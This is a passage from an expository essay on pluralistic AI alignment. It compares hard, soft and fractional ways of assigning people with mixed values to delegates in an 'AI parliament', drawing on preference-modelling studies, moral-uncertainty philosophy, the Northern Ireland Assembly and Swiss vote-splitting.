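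*a* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … ,

where the *p*'s are prototypes that all users share and the *w*'s are one user's weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1. Mathematicians call this a convex combination.

Carl, the centrist, fits this model well. If the ideal minimum wage is $15 for A's prototype and zero for B's, and Carl's weights are equal, his ideal is $7.50. Offered $7 or $15, he takes $7, which is 50 cents from his ideal. Under a mixed-membership model with equal weights, he would choose $15 half the time, because A would choose it.

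A model with only A and B as prototypes fits Dana badly. With wages on one axis and abortion on the other, A is at (1, 1) and B is at (0, 0). Every mix of A and B lies on the diagonal between them, with Carl at (0.5, 0.5). Dana agrees with A on wages and with B on abortion, so she belongs at (1, 0). The nearest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), so the model would give her the same weights as Carl. To represent her well, it needs a third prototype near (1, 0).

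PAL's training starts with random prototypes and weights rather than named clusters. It predicts which of two answers each user prefers, then adjusts the prototypes and weights to reduce the errors. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights. Chen and colleagues also built a version in which the prototypes' positions change with the prompt, but each user's weights stay the same.

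The researchers first tested PAL on simulated users. Some simulations placed users between prototypes, and others placed each user exactly at one. When users were spread between prototypes, a model with several prototypes was about 7% more accurate than a model with one. But with too few comparisons per user, adding prototypes could make the predictions worse. In another test, the researchers added colour filters to pictures so that two groups of users preferred different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same taste. This shows that PAL can find distinct groups, but the test had no group with a taste between the two.

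Extra prototypes barely changed accuracy on real people's choices between summaries of online posts. It was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues blame the data, because its collectors gave workers strict rubrics and kept only those whose choices agreed with the researchers' own. In a set of picture comparisons they also used, users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one had judged. If the instructions removed most of the disagreement, there was little left to model. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the results can't show whether prototypes describe real differences in values.

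Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, independently tested PAL on two sets of real users, one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and one from PRISM, an international study focused on values and controversial opinions. They compared PAL with a reward model that made the same predictions for everyone.

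| Users and size of base model | PAL | Same model for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3 billion parameters | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion parameters | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| PRISM, 3 billion parameters | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| PRISM, 8 billion parameters | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAL, because Ryan and colleagues trained the common model on much more data. PAL also had little data on each user, with a median of seven comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. If Nora had answered only seven questions, the standard error of her degree of membership would be about 0.31, which is too large to tell a moderate from a committed member of either cluster.

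### Weights that depend on the question

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights change with the prompt. Their system contains several reward models, each of which scores possible replies in its own way. For a prompt *x*, the probability that reply *a* beats reply *b* is

Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) × σ(*r*ₖ(*x*, *a*) − *r*ₖ(*x*, *b*)).

Here *r*ₖ is the score from reward model *k*, *w*ₖ(*x*) is that model's weight for this prompt, and σ(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*t*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. In principle this suits Dana, whose weight on A could be 1 for prompts about wages and 0 for prompts about abortion.

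At first, though, the weights depend only on the prompt, so Dana and Eric would get the same weights if they asked the same question. A second stage distinguishes them by adding a description of what the user wants. For each example, the training procedure multiplies each reward model's weight by *e*^(−loss ÷ τ), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The loss is small if the model predicted the user's choice well, and the constant τ controls how fast the weights change. A small network called a router then learns to produce such weights from the prompt and the description.

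When τ is 1, the update is Bayes' rule applied to a single answer. But the router learns from many answers with the same description, so its weights should settle near the share of answers each reward model accounts for, and needn't move towards 0 or 1 as Nora's posterior did.

Shen and colleagues trained the router on 50 examples for each criterion a user might care about, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. They compared the router with a single reward model and with a mixture with fixed weights, as in MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that groups people by their preferences. RPR and HelpSteer2 are public collections of replies rated on such criteria.

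| Method | Trained and tested on RPR | Trained and tested on HelpSteer2 | Trained on HelpSteer2, tested on RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 65.9% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 78.4% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 82.2% | 78.3% | 81.3% |

MiCRo gained two to four percentage points over fixed weights, though not on every criterion. On the first test, its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 87.0% for user-friendliness but fell from 63.9% to 62.9% for creativity.

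These results support using different weights for different questions. They don't show that a system could infer the pattern of Dana's loyalties from her past answers. The descriptions stated outright which criterion mattered, and the researchers had partly constructed them by adding instructions to ordinary prompts. The researchers acknowledge that real users often leave their intentions unstated. The criteria are also qualities of good writing, and people who disagree over abortion may not behave like people who disagree over how funny a reply should be.

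### Different clusters that fit the same answers

All of these models estimate the clusters as well as the weights, and sometimes two quite different sets of clusters fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. More data of the same kind won't help, because both versions of the model predict exactly the same data.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four replies, numbered here 1 to 4. In one population, half of the people rank them 1-2-3-4 and the other half 2-1-4-3. In another, half rank them 1-2-4-3 and half 2-1-3-4. A researcher who shows each person only two or three of the replies will get the same results from both populations. In each, half of the people prefer 1 to 2 and half prefer 3 to 4, and the researcher needs rankings of all four replies to tell whether these are the same people.

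The same problem can hide people like Dana. Suppose the choice between 1 and 2 is about redistribution and the choice between 3 and 4 is about abortion. The first population then consists of ordinary members of A and B, and the second entirely of people like Dana and Eric. If each respondent answers only one of the two questions, or the researcher doesn't keep track of who gave which answer, the researcher can't tell a society of two opposed camps from one in which everybody is cross-pressured. The simple remedy here is to ask each person both questions and keep their answers together.

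Identifying more clusters requires longer rankings. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof about the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking a favourite from the remaining options, with probabilities that depend on each option's score. A mixture of *k* such models is not identifiable from rankings of *m* options if *m* ≤ 2*k* − 1. Two clusters therefore need rankings of at least four options, and three clusters need at least six. But most preference data for AI training are choices between two replies. In a simulation with three or four clusters, a model trained on such pairs recovered the clusters no better than random guessing.

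MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by having a language model write extra replies and placing them all below the replies that people ranked. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the mixture identifiable under certain conditions, one of which is that there are at least as many extra replies as clusters.

MoPLEx was tested on rankings made according to four different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and on choices made by 12 synthetic personas. It assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion. Three earlier methods, including MiCRo, got about 27% right, and guessing would give 25%. With the personas, MoPLEx scored 57.1%, compared with 18% to 20% for the others. In the persona test, the improvement from adding replies levelled off at about 26 replies per ranking, close to the minimum of 24 that the theorem gives for 12 clusters.

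Nobody ranked the extra replies, so the additional information comes from assuming that they rank below the originals. Other ranking models scored 81% of the extra replies below the originals, which makes the assumption reasonable for this purpose. It is harder to defend when the options are policies, because a newly written one might be the compromise that a centrist likes best. The tests could also check their results against clusters known in advance, which a designer studying a real population would not have.

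Mixed-membership and prototype models have a further ambiguity, because a person's weights depend on how extreme the clusters are. Nora says yes 60% of the time. Her membership in A is 0.67 if A's members say yes with probability 0.8 and B's with 0.2. It becomes 0.75 if those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.60 if they are 1 and 0. If everyone in the population says yes between 30% and 70% of the time, all three descriptions can fit equally well but give people different weights. In a population that says yes 60% of the time on average, A's seat share would range from 60% to 75%, depending on the description the designer picked. The designer needs some outside basis for choosing between them, such as a set of people who clearly count as typical members of each cluster.

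*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that a cluster can help predict answers without corresponding to any real community or stable set of values. It suggests checking whether the same clusters reappear in new samples of the data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they improve predictions already based on a few of the person's earlier answers. If researchers give the clusters labels such as "egalitarian", they should confirm those labels with actual people. A parliament needs these checks more than a recommendation system does, because its delegates will bargain on questions that no survey covered.

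### Comparisons of hard and soft grouping

To compare hard and soft grouping directly, researchers could take people who lie between clusters, use some of their answers to estimate their memberships, and predict the remaining answers both from the best-fitting cluster alone and from the weighted mix. No published study seems to have done this. The main tests of PAL varied the number of prototypes, those of MiCRo compared fixed weights with weights that depend on the prompt, and those of MoPLEx measured how often it recovered known labels.

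*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers simulated 30 users who judged the movements of virtual robots as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, so many of them lay between clusters. The researchers grouped the users and trained one robot controller per group. Each group's reward model learned only from its own members in the hard version, and also learned a little from everybody else in the "leaky" version.

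The leaky version did better in all four simulated environments. On a scale from 0 to 1, average satisfaction rose by 0.008 to 0.032 overall and by 0.009 to 0.117 among the least satisfied 30% of users. So a strict division can give worse results even when the only aim is to learn what each group wants, especially when groups are small.

Every user still got the controller of a single group. The leak was also the same for everyone, so a user on the border between two groups counted no more towards the second group than a user at the centre of the first. Kim and colleagues worried that full soft assignment would blur the groups, but their main comparison didn't include it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people between clusters do better with divided weights.

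A proper test would also have to score the predicted probabilities. Most of these studies count how often a model picks the answer the person gave, which can hide the difference entirely. For Nora, cluster A alone predicts a yes with probability 0.8, and the weighted mix predicts it with probability 0.6. Both would guess yes every time and be right 60% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), distinguishes them. It is 0.28 for cluster A and 0.24 for the mix, and lower is better.

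## Hard assignment: counting each person in one cluster

Hard assignment requires the designer to know only whether cluster A fits Nora better than cluster B does, not how fully she belongs to A. In the formula for seat shares, each person has a weight of 1 for one delegate and 0 for all the others.

### The procedure

A designer can carry it out in four steps:

1. Choose the number of clusters, *K*.
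2. Place each person in the cluster that fits her best.
3. Work out each delegate's position from the answers of the cluster's members.
4. Give each delegate a seat share equal to the number of members divided by the size of the population.

K-means is a common method for the second step. It starts with *K* guessed centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats the assignment and the move until nobody changes cluster.

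For the first step, designers often use the silhouette score. A person's score is (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*), where *a* is her average distance from the other members of her cluster and *b* is her average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means she is well inside her cluster, and a score near 0 means she is on the border. The designer tries several values of *K* and usually keeps the one with the highest average score.

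The third step matters most to people who fit their cluster badly. Suppose cluster A has 50 typical members and ten people like Dana, who side with A only on economics. If A's delegate follows the majority of members on each question, the ten have no effect on the delegate's social policy, even though the delegate's seats include theirs. If the delegate instead takes the average on a scale from 0 (restrictive) to 1 (permissive), with the 50 at 1 and the ten at 0, the delegate's position moves from 1 to 0.83. The 50 won't like that change, and the new position is still far from what Dana wants.

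### People near a boundary

Chance can decide which cluster a person near a boundary is put in. Suppose that in the long run A's members say yes to 80% of questions, B's members to 20%, and someone like Nora to 60%. After ten questions, the designer puts her in A if she has given six or more yeses, puts her in B if she has given four or fewer, and flips a coin if she has given exactly five. She has a 73% chance of being put in A and a 27% chance of being put in B. Two surveys would therefore put her in different clusters with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%. For a typical member of A, that probability is 4%.

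With 100 questions, Nora's chance of switching also falls to about 4%. For a person exactly halfway between the clusters, the chance stays at 50% however long the survey is. Across a large population, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the seat totals, but each misplaced person still has a delegate from the wrong cluster.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, used k-means to group people who had labelled tweets as sexist or not sexist. They described each annotator by three numbers: how often she labelled a tweet sexist, how often she agreed with the majority of the six people who labelled the same tweet, and how evenly she used the two labels. The 348 annotators of English tweets fell into three clusters.

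| Cluster | Annotators | Average share of tweets labelled sexist | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

Each annotator labelled only about 57 tweets. Someone whose long-run rate is 33%, about halfway between the first two clusters, could easily be put in either by chance, because the standard error of her measured rate is about six percentage points. Each group of six also labelled a different set of tweets, so two people with the same standards could have different rates because one saw more offensive tweets.

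The researchers found no significant link between the clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Grouping people by demographics instead of surveying them would have produced quite different clusters.

### Whether a middle group exists

The choice of *K* can create or remove a middle group. Suppose 40 people stand at 1 on a ten-point scale, 20 at 5 and 40 at 9. With three clusters, the delegates get 40, 20 and 40 seats. With two, k-means puts all 20 people in the middle on the same side, because splitting them evenly would give a larger sum of squared distances from the centres (256 instead of 213). One delegate then gets 60 seats and the other 40. The starting guesses for the centres determine which side gets the 60 seats, and so could decide every majority vote. If the 20 join the people at 9, their delegate's average position is 7.7, which nobody in the population holds.

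The number of clusters with the highest silhouette score isn't always the right one. For the 390 annotators of Spanish tweets, Mohammadi and colleagues got a score of 0.465 with two clusters and 0.349 with three. But the two-cluster version put people who labelled 7% of tweets sexist in the same cluster as people who labelled 89%, so a delegate for both would have had to represent opposite views. Two of the three measures help explain this grouping. A person who says yes 20% of the time divides her answers exactly as unevenly as one who says yes 80% of the time, and the two may also agree with the majority equally often.

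The researchers overrode the score and used three clusters, with 67, 234 and 89 members. That was sensible, but the number of delegates then depended on their judgment of which differences mattered. The choice of measures was just as important. When they left out how often each person said yes and again used three clusters, the sizes became 28, 99 and 263, and the new groups barely resembled the old ones.

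Practical convenience can also determine the number of clusters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators who tended to give the same labels, because training a separate model for each person becomes impractical when a dataset has thousands of annotators. They based the number of clusters on the smallest number of people who had labelled any one text, and preferred an odd number so that the clusters' votes couldn't tie. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, at least three people had labelled each text, so they grouped the eleven annotators into three clusters. This suits a labelling task, but the number doesn't depend on how many distinct outlooks the annotators held. They report that, across 40 datasets, grouping improved on both majority voting and individual models. However, they scored the results against the majority's labels, so the test favours agreement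 with the majority and can't show whether minorities were better represented.

### My Favourite Theory

Hard assignment gives a person's whole unit of representation to the cluster in which she has the largest membership weight, and her other sympathies get none. Philosophers call the same rule My Favourite Theory when someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct follows the one in which she has the most credence. Newberry and Ord point out that this amounts to a moral parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Hard assignment applies the rule within each person, so different people can still have different delegates and a minority in the population keeps its seats.

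The rule is easy to use and doesn't require comparing how much is at stake according to different theories. But its verdict depends on how one counts theories. In Newberry and Ord's example, a person has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism. She finds ten variants of utilitarianism equally plausible, so she has 9% credence in each. Egoism is now her favourite theory, and the rule requires her to follow it even where she is 90% sure it is wrong.

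If 100 people held exactly these views, a parliament with one utilitarian delegate and one egoist would give all 100 seats to the utilitarian, while one with ten utilitarian delegates and one egoist would give them all to the egoist.

The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. Suppose 40 people belong firmly to A, 30 belong firmly to B, and 30 have weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. With two clusters, B gets 60 seats and A gets 40. The designer then notices that B contains a religious and a secular wing and gives each wing its own delegate. If the wings divide B's firm members and the mixed people's weight equally, each mixed person now has 0.4 on A and 0.3 on each wing. All 30 are then assigned to A, which gets 70 seats while the wings get 30 combined. Nobody's values have changed, and the two wings might vote the same way on every issue before the parliament.

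Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that this leaves everyone with a tiny credence in their favourite theory. They describe Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions with 1% each. On every version, she should choose the more equal of two distributions, but under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule she must do what utilitarianism recommends.

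Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but this principle can lead them in a cycle over a series of choices. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but if they do, there is a proper way to group theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a bias against theories containing an arbitrary number may be justified, since arbitrariness counts against a theory.

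These answers are weaker for a parliament of people. Any two people will eventually disagree about something, so the strict counting rule would give everyone her own cluster. The point about arbitrariness doesn't apply either, because a person's claim to be represented can't depend on whether her outlook comes in many varieties. A designer could group delegates who would vote alike on the questions the parliament will decide, but she would have to know those questions in advance.

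Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory anyway, for a different reason. Suppose Mina is evenly divided between A's and B's outlooks, and she is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 according to the outlook the argument favoured and 1 according to the other, and a compromise worth 4 according to both. My Favourite Theory always tells her to take the bold option. If A's outlook is in fact correct, the chance that the argument will favour it is 60%, so by A's standards the policy is worth

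0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

By B's standards it is also worth 3.4. Always choosing the compromise would be worth 4 by both.

Moving Mina to a new cluster each time she changed her mind would carry the same risk, because whichever delegate represented her would push for the bold option. In a parliament, that delegate might still accept a compromise when bargaining with the others, but Mina's own doubts would not have contributed to it.

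### Delegates trained on their own members

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early AI system of this kind. The designer chooses the number of clusters, and the system fits one reward model per cluster using a version of the EM algorithm. In each round, the algorithm places every person wholly in the cluster whose model best predicts her choices.

The system has no seats or votes. At each step of training, it finds the cluster whose members the AI currently serves worst, according to that cluster's reward model, and adjusts the AI to raise their score. In symbols, it looks for the behaviour π that maximises

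minᵤ *F*ᵤ(π) − β × (distance of π from the original model),

where *F*ᵤ(π) is the average reward for cluster *u* and β sets the penalty for changing the AI too much.

The formula doesn't include headcount, so a cluster of five people has the same protection as one of 500. Splitting a cluster into two identical ones changes nothing, because the lowest score stays the same. Merging clusters can harm a small group, because it no longer has its own score for the system to raise. People between clusters also have no score of their own, because the formula contains only the clusters' rewards.

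Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model, without clusters. It predicted 70.4% of one group's choices when two groups of simulated users were equally large, but only 42.0% when the other group was ten times larger. They then trained a language model with their own method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. The trained model's answers won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data gave win rates of 55.1% and 45.1%.

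The gap partly reflects the lopsided data. The clusters seem to have come from equally large groups, and with equal groups the single reward model scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Compared with those figures, the gain is modest for one group and larger for the other. After four rounds, the system had put all 60 simulated users in the right cluster, but each user belonged to one of two distinct groups, so the experiment included nobody like Nora or Dana. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining preferences that needs less computation, criticises the method as computationally demanding and unstable in training.

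Mohammadi and colleagues came closer to a working parliament. They trained a separate language model as the delegate for each of three clusters, and the delegates voted on whether a tweet was sexist. Each delegate had one vote regardless of cluster size, so a member of the smallest English cluster had 4.6 times the weight of a member of the largest. If seats had been proportional to cluster size, the middle cluster, which was the largest, would have held 64% of them and won every majority vote by itself.

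Their results also show that a delegate can become more extreme than its members. After ordinary training on their clusters' labels, with some shared examples mixed in, the English delegates labelled 21%, 43% and 65% of tweets sexist, almost exactly the same rates as their members. The researchers then trained each delegate further on tweets that divided the clusters, rewarding it for taking its own cluster's side. The first delegate's rate fell to 1.5% and the third's rose to 95.3%. This would hurt members near a boundary between clusters most, because their delegate has moved furthest from them.

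The vote still matched the majority of human annotators on 86.6% of tweets. The two extreme delegates nearly always cancelled each other out, so the middle one decided the vote. A designer who checked only the parliament's decisions could have missed that two of its three delegates no longer represented anyone. The two rates returned to 22.8% and 55.0% when the second round of training also included tweets on which the clusters agreed.

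### Designations in the Northern Ireland Assembly

The Northern Ireland Assembly applies hard assignment to its own members. Each member designates as a Unionist, a Nationalist or Other. Unionists want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, and Nationalists want a united Ireland. For some decisions, the Northern Ireland Act 1998 requires cross-community support, which a motion can win in either of two ways:

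- more than half of all members voting, including more than half of the Unionists and more than half of the Nationalists
- at least 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the Unionists and 40% of the Nationalists

The votes of Others count only towards the overall figure. The 2022 election returned 37 Unionists, 35 Nationalists and 18 Others. If everybody votes, 23 Unionists can block a motion that the other 67 members support, because only 14 of the 37 Unionists (38%) are in favour. If all 18 Others oppose a motion that everyone else supports, it passes with 80% of the vote.

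This gives members a reason to choose the designation that counts for more. In November 2001, David Trimble and Mark Durkan stood jointly for First Minister and deputy First Minister, which required majorities of both Unionists and Nationalists. They won most of the votes overall but narrowly missed a majority among the Unionists. Three members of the Alliance Party, which takes neither side on the union, then changed their designation from Other to Unionist, though their constitutional views hadn't changed. The pair won a second vote four days after the first. Since a 2006 amendment, members may change their designation only if they join or leave a party.

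People might behave the same way in an AI parliament if they chose their own clusters and knew that some clusters had more power per member. The seat totals would then partly reflect tactical choices. Clusters that a model infers from people's answers are harder to manipulate, but respondents who understood the model could still adjust their answers strategically.

### What a single delegate is good for

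Despite these faults, hard assignment has advantages. Anyone can check the seat totals by counting the names on a list. A person can look up who represents her, compare that delegate's votes with her own wishes, and complain or ask to move to another cluster. If several delegates each held a fraction of her weight, she would find it harder to tell which had let her down. Hard assignment also fits how many people see themselves. Gustafsson observes that people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by the theory they like best.

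These advantages depend on what people know and are allowed to do. The annotators in the sexism study never learned which cluster they were in, so nobody could have objected to being assigned a delegate that labelled 95% of tweets sexist. For accountability, the designer would have to publish the assignments, or at least tell each person her own, and give people a way to change them.

Hard assignment barely changes how people well inside a cluster are represented, since nearly all their weight would go to that cluster under any method. If they make up most of the population, a designer could reasonably keep hard assignment for its simplicity and look for a separate remedy for everyone else.

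### A separate delegate for the middle

One remedy is to give the people between A and B their own delegate. This works well for centrists like Carl because they want similar things, so their average position is close to what each of them wants. Their delegate can propose the middle option, and if neither large cluster has a majority, both need her vote.

Dana and Eric would gain much less, because they disagree on every economic and social question. A delegate who takes the average suits neither of them. If she follows the majority, and the cluster contains 12 people like Dana and eight like Eric, she always agrees with Dana. Eric would be better off in A or B, where he would get his way on half the questions.

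The more a cluster's members differ, the less well a shared delegate can represent them. Suppose each member answers a list of yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each one. In a cluster of 21, a delegate who follows the majority agrees with each member on 59% of the questions on average. In a cluster of 101, this falls to 54%, compared with 50% for a delegate who votes at random. So the large size of a middle cluster isn't evidence that its members have much in common.

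The designer can test for this by checking how often the members agree. In the large middle cluster of the English sexism data, members sided with the majority of their six-person groups 87% of the time. Random coin flips would give 73%, excluding ties, because each person counts towards the majority. These annotators therefore seem to share a real standard, although Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that data on particular topics might divide them further. The Assembly's Others have less in common. They include Alliance, which is neutral on the union, and People Before Profit, a socialist party that favours a united Ireland.

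When the members disagree, the designer can look for a common pattern of views and seat a delegate for it. If many members share Dana's views, a delegate who sides with A on economics and with B on social questions would serve them as well as A's delegate serves A. But the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of issues. Five yes-or-no issues allow 30 combinations besides the two that match A or B throughout. If 200 people in a population of 1,000 were split evenly among those 30, each combination would have about seven supporters, and a parliament with a delegate for each would no longer be small.

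## Fractional assignment: dividing a person's share among delegates in fixed proportions

Fractional assignment divides the share of a person with mixed values among the parliament's existing delegates, because the parliament can't seat a delegate for every combination of views. The share is divided according to her membership weights, which the designer may estimate or ask her to state.

### Adding up the weights

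Under fractional assignment, each delegate's seats are the sum of everyone's weights for that delegate. Hard assignment counts only each person's top priority, so a value that many people hold as a second priority gets nothing from them.

The two rules differ most when everyone has the same second priority. Suppose 60 of 100 people give 0.8 of their weight to A, the other 40 give 0.8 to B, and all 100 give the remaining 0.2 to a delegate for animal welfare.

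| Delegate | Seats under hard assignment | Seats under fractional assignment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 × 0.8 = 48 |
| B | 40 | 40 × 0.8 = 32 |
| Animal welfare | 0 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |

Animals can still get some weight under hard assignment. If A's delegate takes her positions from her members' answers, she will care about animals a little, as they do. But she can trade that concern away for something A wants more, and no other delegate has the job of stopping her.

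Twenty seats can also bring far more than a fifth of the influence. With 60 seats, A wins every majority vote. With 48, 32 and 20, any two delegates can outvote the third, so the animal-welfare delegate decides every question on which A and B disagree. That includes taxes, on which her supporters gave her no instructions. She could trade her vote on taxes for better treatment of farm animals. People who gave her 0.2 may only have meant that animals should count for something in decisions that affect them. Under proportional chances voting without bargaining, her preferred option would have a 20% chance of winning on each question, which is closer to what the weights suggest.

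Fractional assignment is less sensitive than hard assignment to how the designer draws the clusters. In the earlier example, splitting B into a religious and a secular wing raised A from 40 seats to 70 under hard assignment. Under fractional assignment, A has 52 seats both before and after the split (40 from its firm members and 12 from the 30 people whose weight for A is 0.4), and the two wings share the other 48.

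Small errors do less damage to people near a boundary, because a slightly wrong weight moves a small part of a seat instead of a whole one. But they can add up to seats for a cluster that nobody supports. Suppose everyone's true weight on a third cluster is zero, the estimates have a standard error of 0.08, and the model turns negative estimates into zeros. Only the upward errors remain, so the average estimate is about 0.03 and the cluster gets about three seats in a hundred. A designer could avoid this by ignoring very small weights, but that would also ignore some real but minor commitments.

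### Half a seat for each side

Half a seat for A and half a seat for B don't add up to a voice for Dana, who sides with A on economic questions and with B on social ones. Suppose both delegates vote for their full programmes. A person with weight *w* in A adds *w* votes to A's side and 1 − *w* to B's, so on every issue where the two differ she changes A's margin by

*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1.

A person with a weight of 0.8 on A adds 0.6 of a vote to A's margin. Dana's weight is 0.5, so she adds nothing on any question, and neither would a thousand people like her. In a lottery, though, those thousand people would move the odds on every question closer to 50-50. This would help them on the questions they were likely to lose and hurt them on the others.

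Someone who leans towards one cluster can have less net influence under fractional assignment than under hard assignment. For example, a person might side with A on six questions out of ten and have a weight of 0.6 in A. Hard assignment adds a full vote to the side she wants on six questions and to the side she opposes on four, for a net gain of two votes. Fractional assignment adds 0.2 of a vote (0.6 minus 0.4) to her side on six questions and subtracts 0.2 on four, for a net gain of 0.4. Dividing her weight reduces the harm on the four questions and the benefit on the six by the same proportion.

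Carl, the centrist, loses nothing by being divided if the parliament averages its delegates' positions. In a chamber with 60 seats for a $15 minimum wage and 40 for none, the average is $9.00. Adding a seat for Carl, split evenly between the two sides, lowers the average to about $8.99, and so would adding a personal delegate who asks for $7.50.

Bargaining might give Dana what she wants. If A's delegate gave up the social questions in return for the economic ones, Dana would win on everything. But the delegates could equally make the opposite trade, which would suit Eric, who sides with A on social questions and B on economic ones. Which trade they make depends on what A and B care about most, and Dana's divided seat gives neither a reason to prefer the one she wants.

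### Rounding to whole seats

Summed weights are seldom whole numbers. Newberry and Ord say in a footnote that it isn't clear what a fraction of a delegate would look like. Their solution is to "multiply through", so that a theory that deserves 12.5 delegates in a chamber of 100 gets 25 in a chamber of 200. This always works when the shares are ratios of whole numbers, but the chamber may become very large.

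An AI parliament can avoid rounding by letting one delegate cast 12.5 votes. Rounding matters if the designer wants a few delegates with equal votes, for instance because each is a separate AI agent that costs money to run.

In a small chamber, the rounding method can decide who holds power. With three seats, shares of 48% for A, 32% for B and 20% for animal welfare come to 1.44, 0.96 and 0.60 seats. Hamilton's method gives each delegate the whole part of its share and the remaining seats to the largest fractions, so each delegate gets one seat. Jefferson's method awards seats one at a time to the delegate with the highest share divided by one more than the seats it already has. A gets two seats, B gets one and animal welfare gets none, so A wins every majority vote.

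The designer should round only the totals. Rounding each person's 0.8 and 0.2 first would turn them into 1 and 0, which is hard assignment.

### Splitting a vote in Swiss elections

In elections to the National Council, the larger chamber of Switzerland's parliament, voters can divide their support among parties. Article 35 of the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (reprinted on droit-bilingue.ch) lets them cross out names on a party's printed list and write in candidates from other lists, which political scientists call panachage. According to *Choose a ballot*, on the Swiss authorities' information site ch.ch, a ballot may contain no more names than the canton has seats, and no name more than twice.

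Swissinfo describes a fictitious canton with four seats, where a voter who leaves a party's list unchanged gives that party four votes. A voter who replaces one name with a candidate from another party gives three votes to the first party and one to the second, or weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In cantons with more seats, voters can divide their votes more finely.

Swiss voters also choose individual candidates, which a person with fixed weights on A and B cannot do. Under the Swiss system, Dana could write in candidates from B's list who share her economic views. But as ch.ch's *Allocation of seats to parties and candidates* explains, seats go first to the lists, in proportion to their total votes, and then to candidates. So her vote might help elect someone from B she disagrees with about economics.

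Voters at least choose how to divide their votes, and outsiders can study those choices. The Federal Statistical Office's *Elections au Conseil national de 2023* (2024) includes data on vote splitting by list and commune.

### The incentive to exaggerate

If people state their own weights, they have a reason to misstate them. Suppose 99 people give A an average weight of 0.5, and one more person wants A to have a 0.6 share of the seats. If she reports 0.6, A's share is (99 × 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.501. If she reports 1, it is 0.505, which is closer to what she wants.

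One person gains very little by exaggerating, but everyone has the same incentive. Suppose 70 of 100 people want A to have 60% of the seats and the other 30 want it to have 20%. Honest reports average 48%. If everyone acts strategically, the 30 report 0% and the 70 raise their reports to about 86% on average, which brings A's share to the 60% they want. Other populations end up closer to hard assignment, with nearly everyone reporting either 0% or 100%.

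Researchers call this problem budget aggregation. Each voter submits an ideal division of a budget, and a rule combines the submissions into one. The budget can consist of parliamentary seats instead of money. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) looked for truthful rules, under which no voter can bring the result closer to her ideal by misreporting it. They measured the distance between two divisions by adding up the absolute differences between the shares.

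With two delegates, a rule can give people no reason to misreport by using a median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose three people want A to have 20%, 50% and 60% of the seats. The average is 43%, and the third person could raise it to 57% by reporting 100%. Freeman and colleagues instead add fixed, invented proposals called phantoms, here 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and take the median of all seven. In order, these are 0, 20, 33, 50, 60, 67 and 100, so A gets 50%. If the third person reports 100%, the median is still 50%. If she reports less than 50%, the result falls further below the 60% she wants.

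The phantoms also protect minorities. If 60 of 100 people want all the seats for A and 40 want them all for B, an ordinary median would give A every seat, while a median with evenly spaced phantoms gives A 60%. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if it divides the seats this way whenever every voter wants them all for one option.

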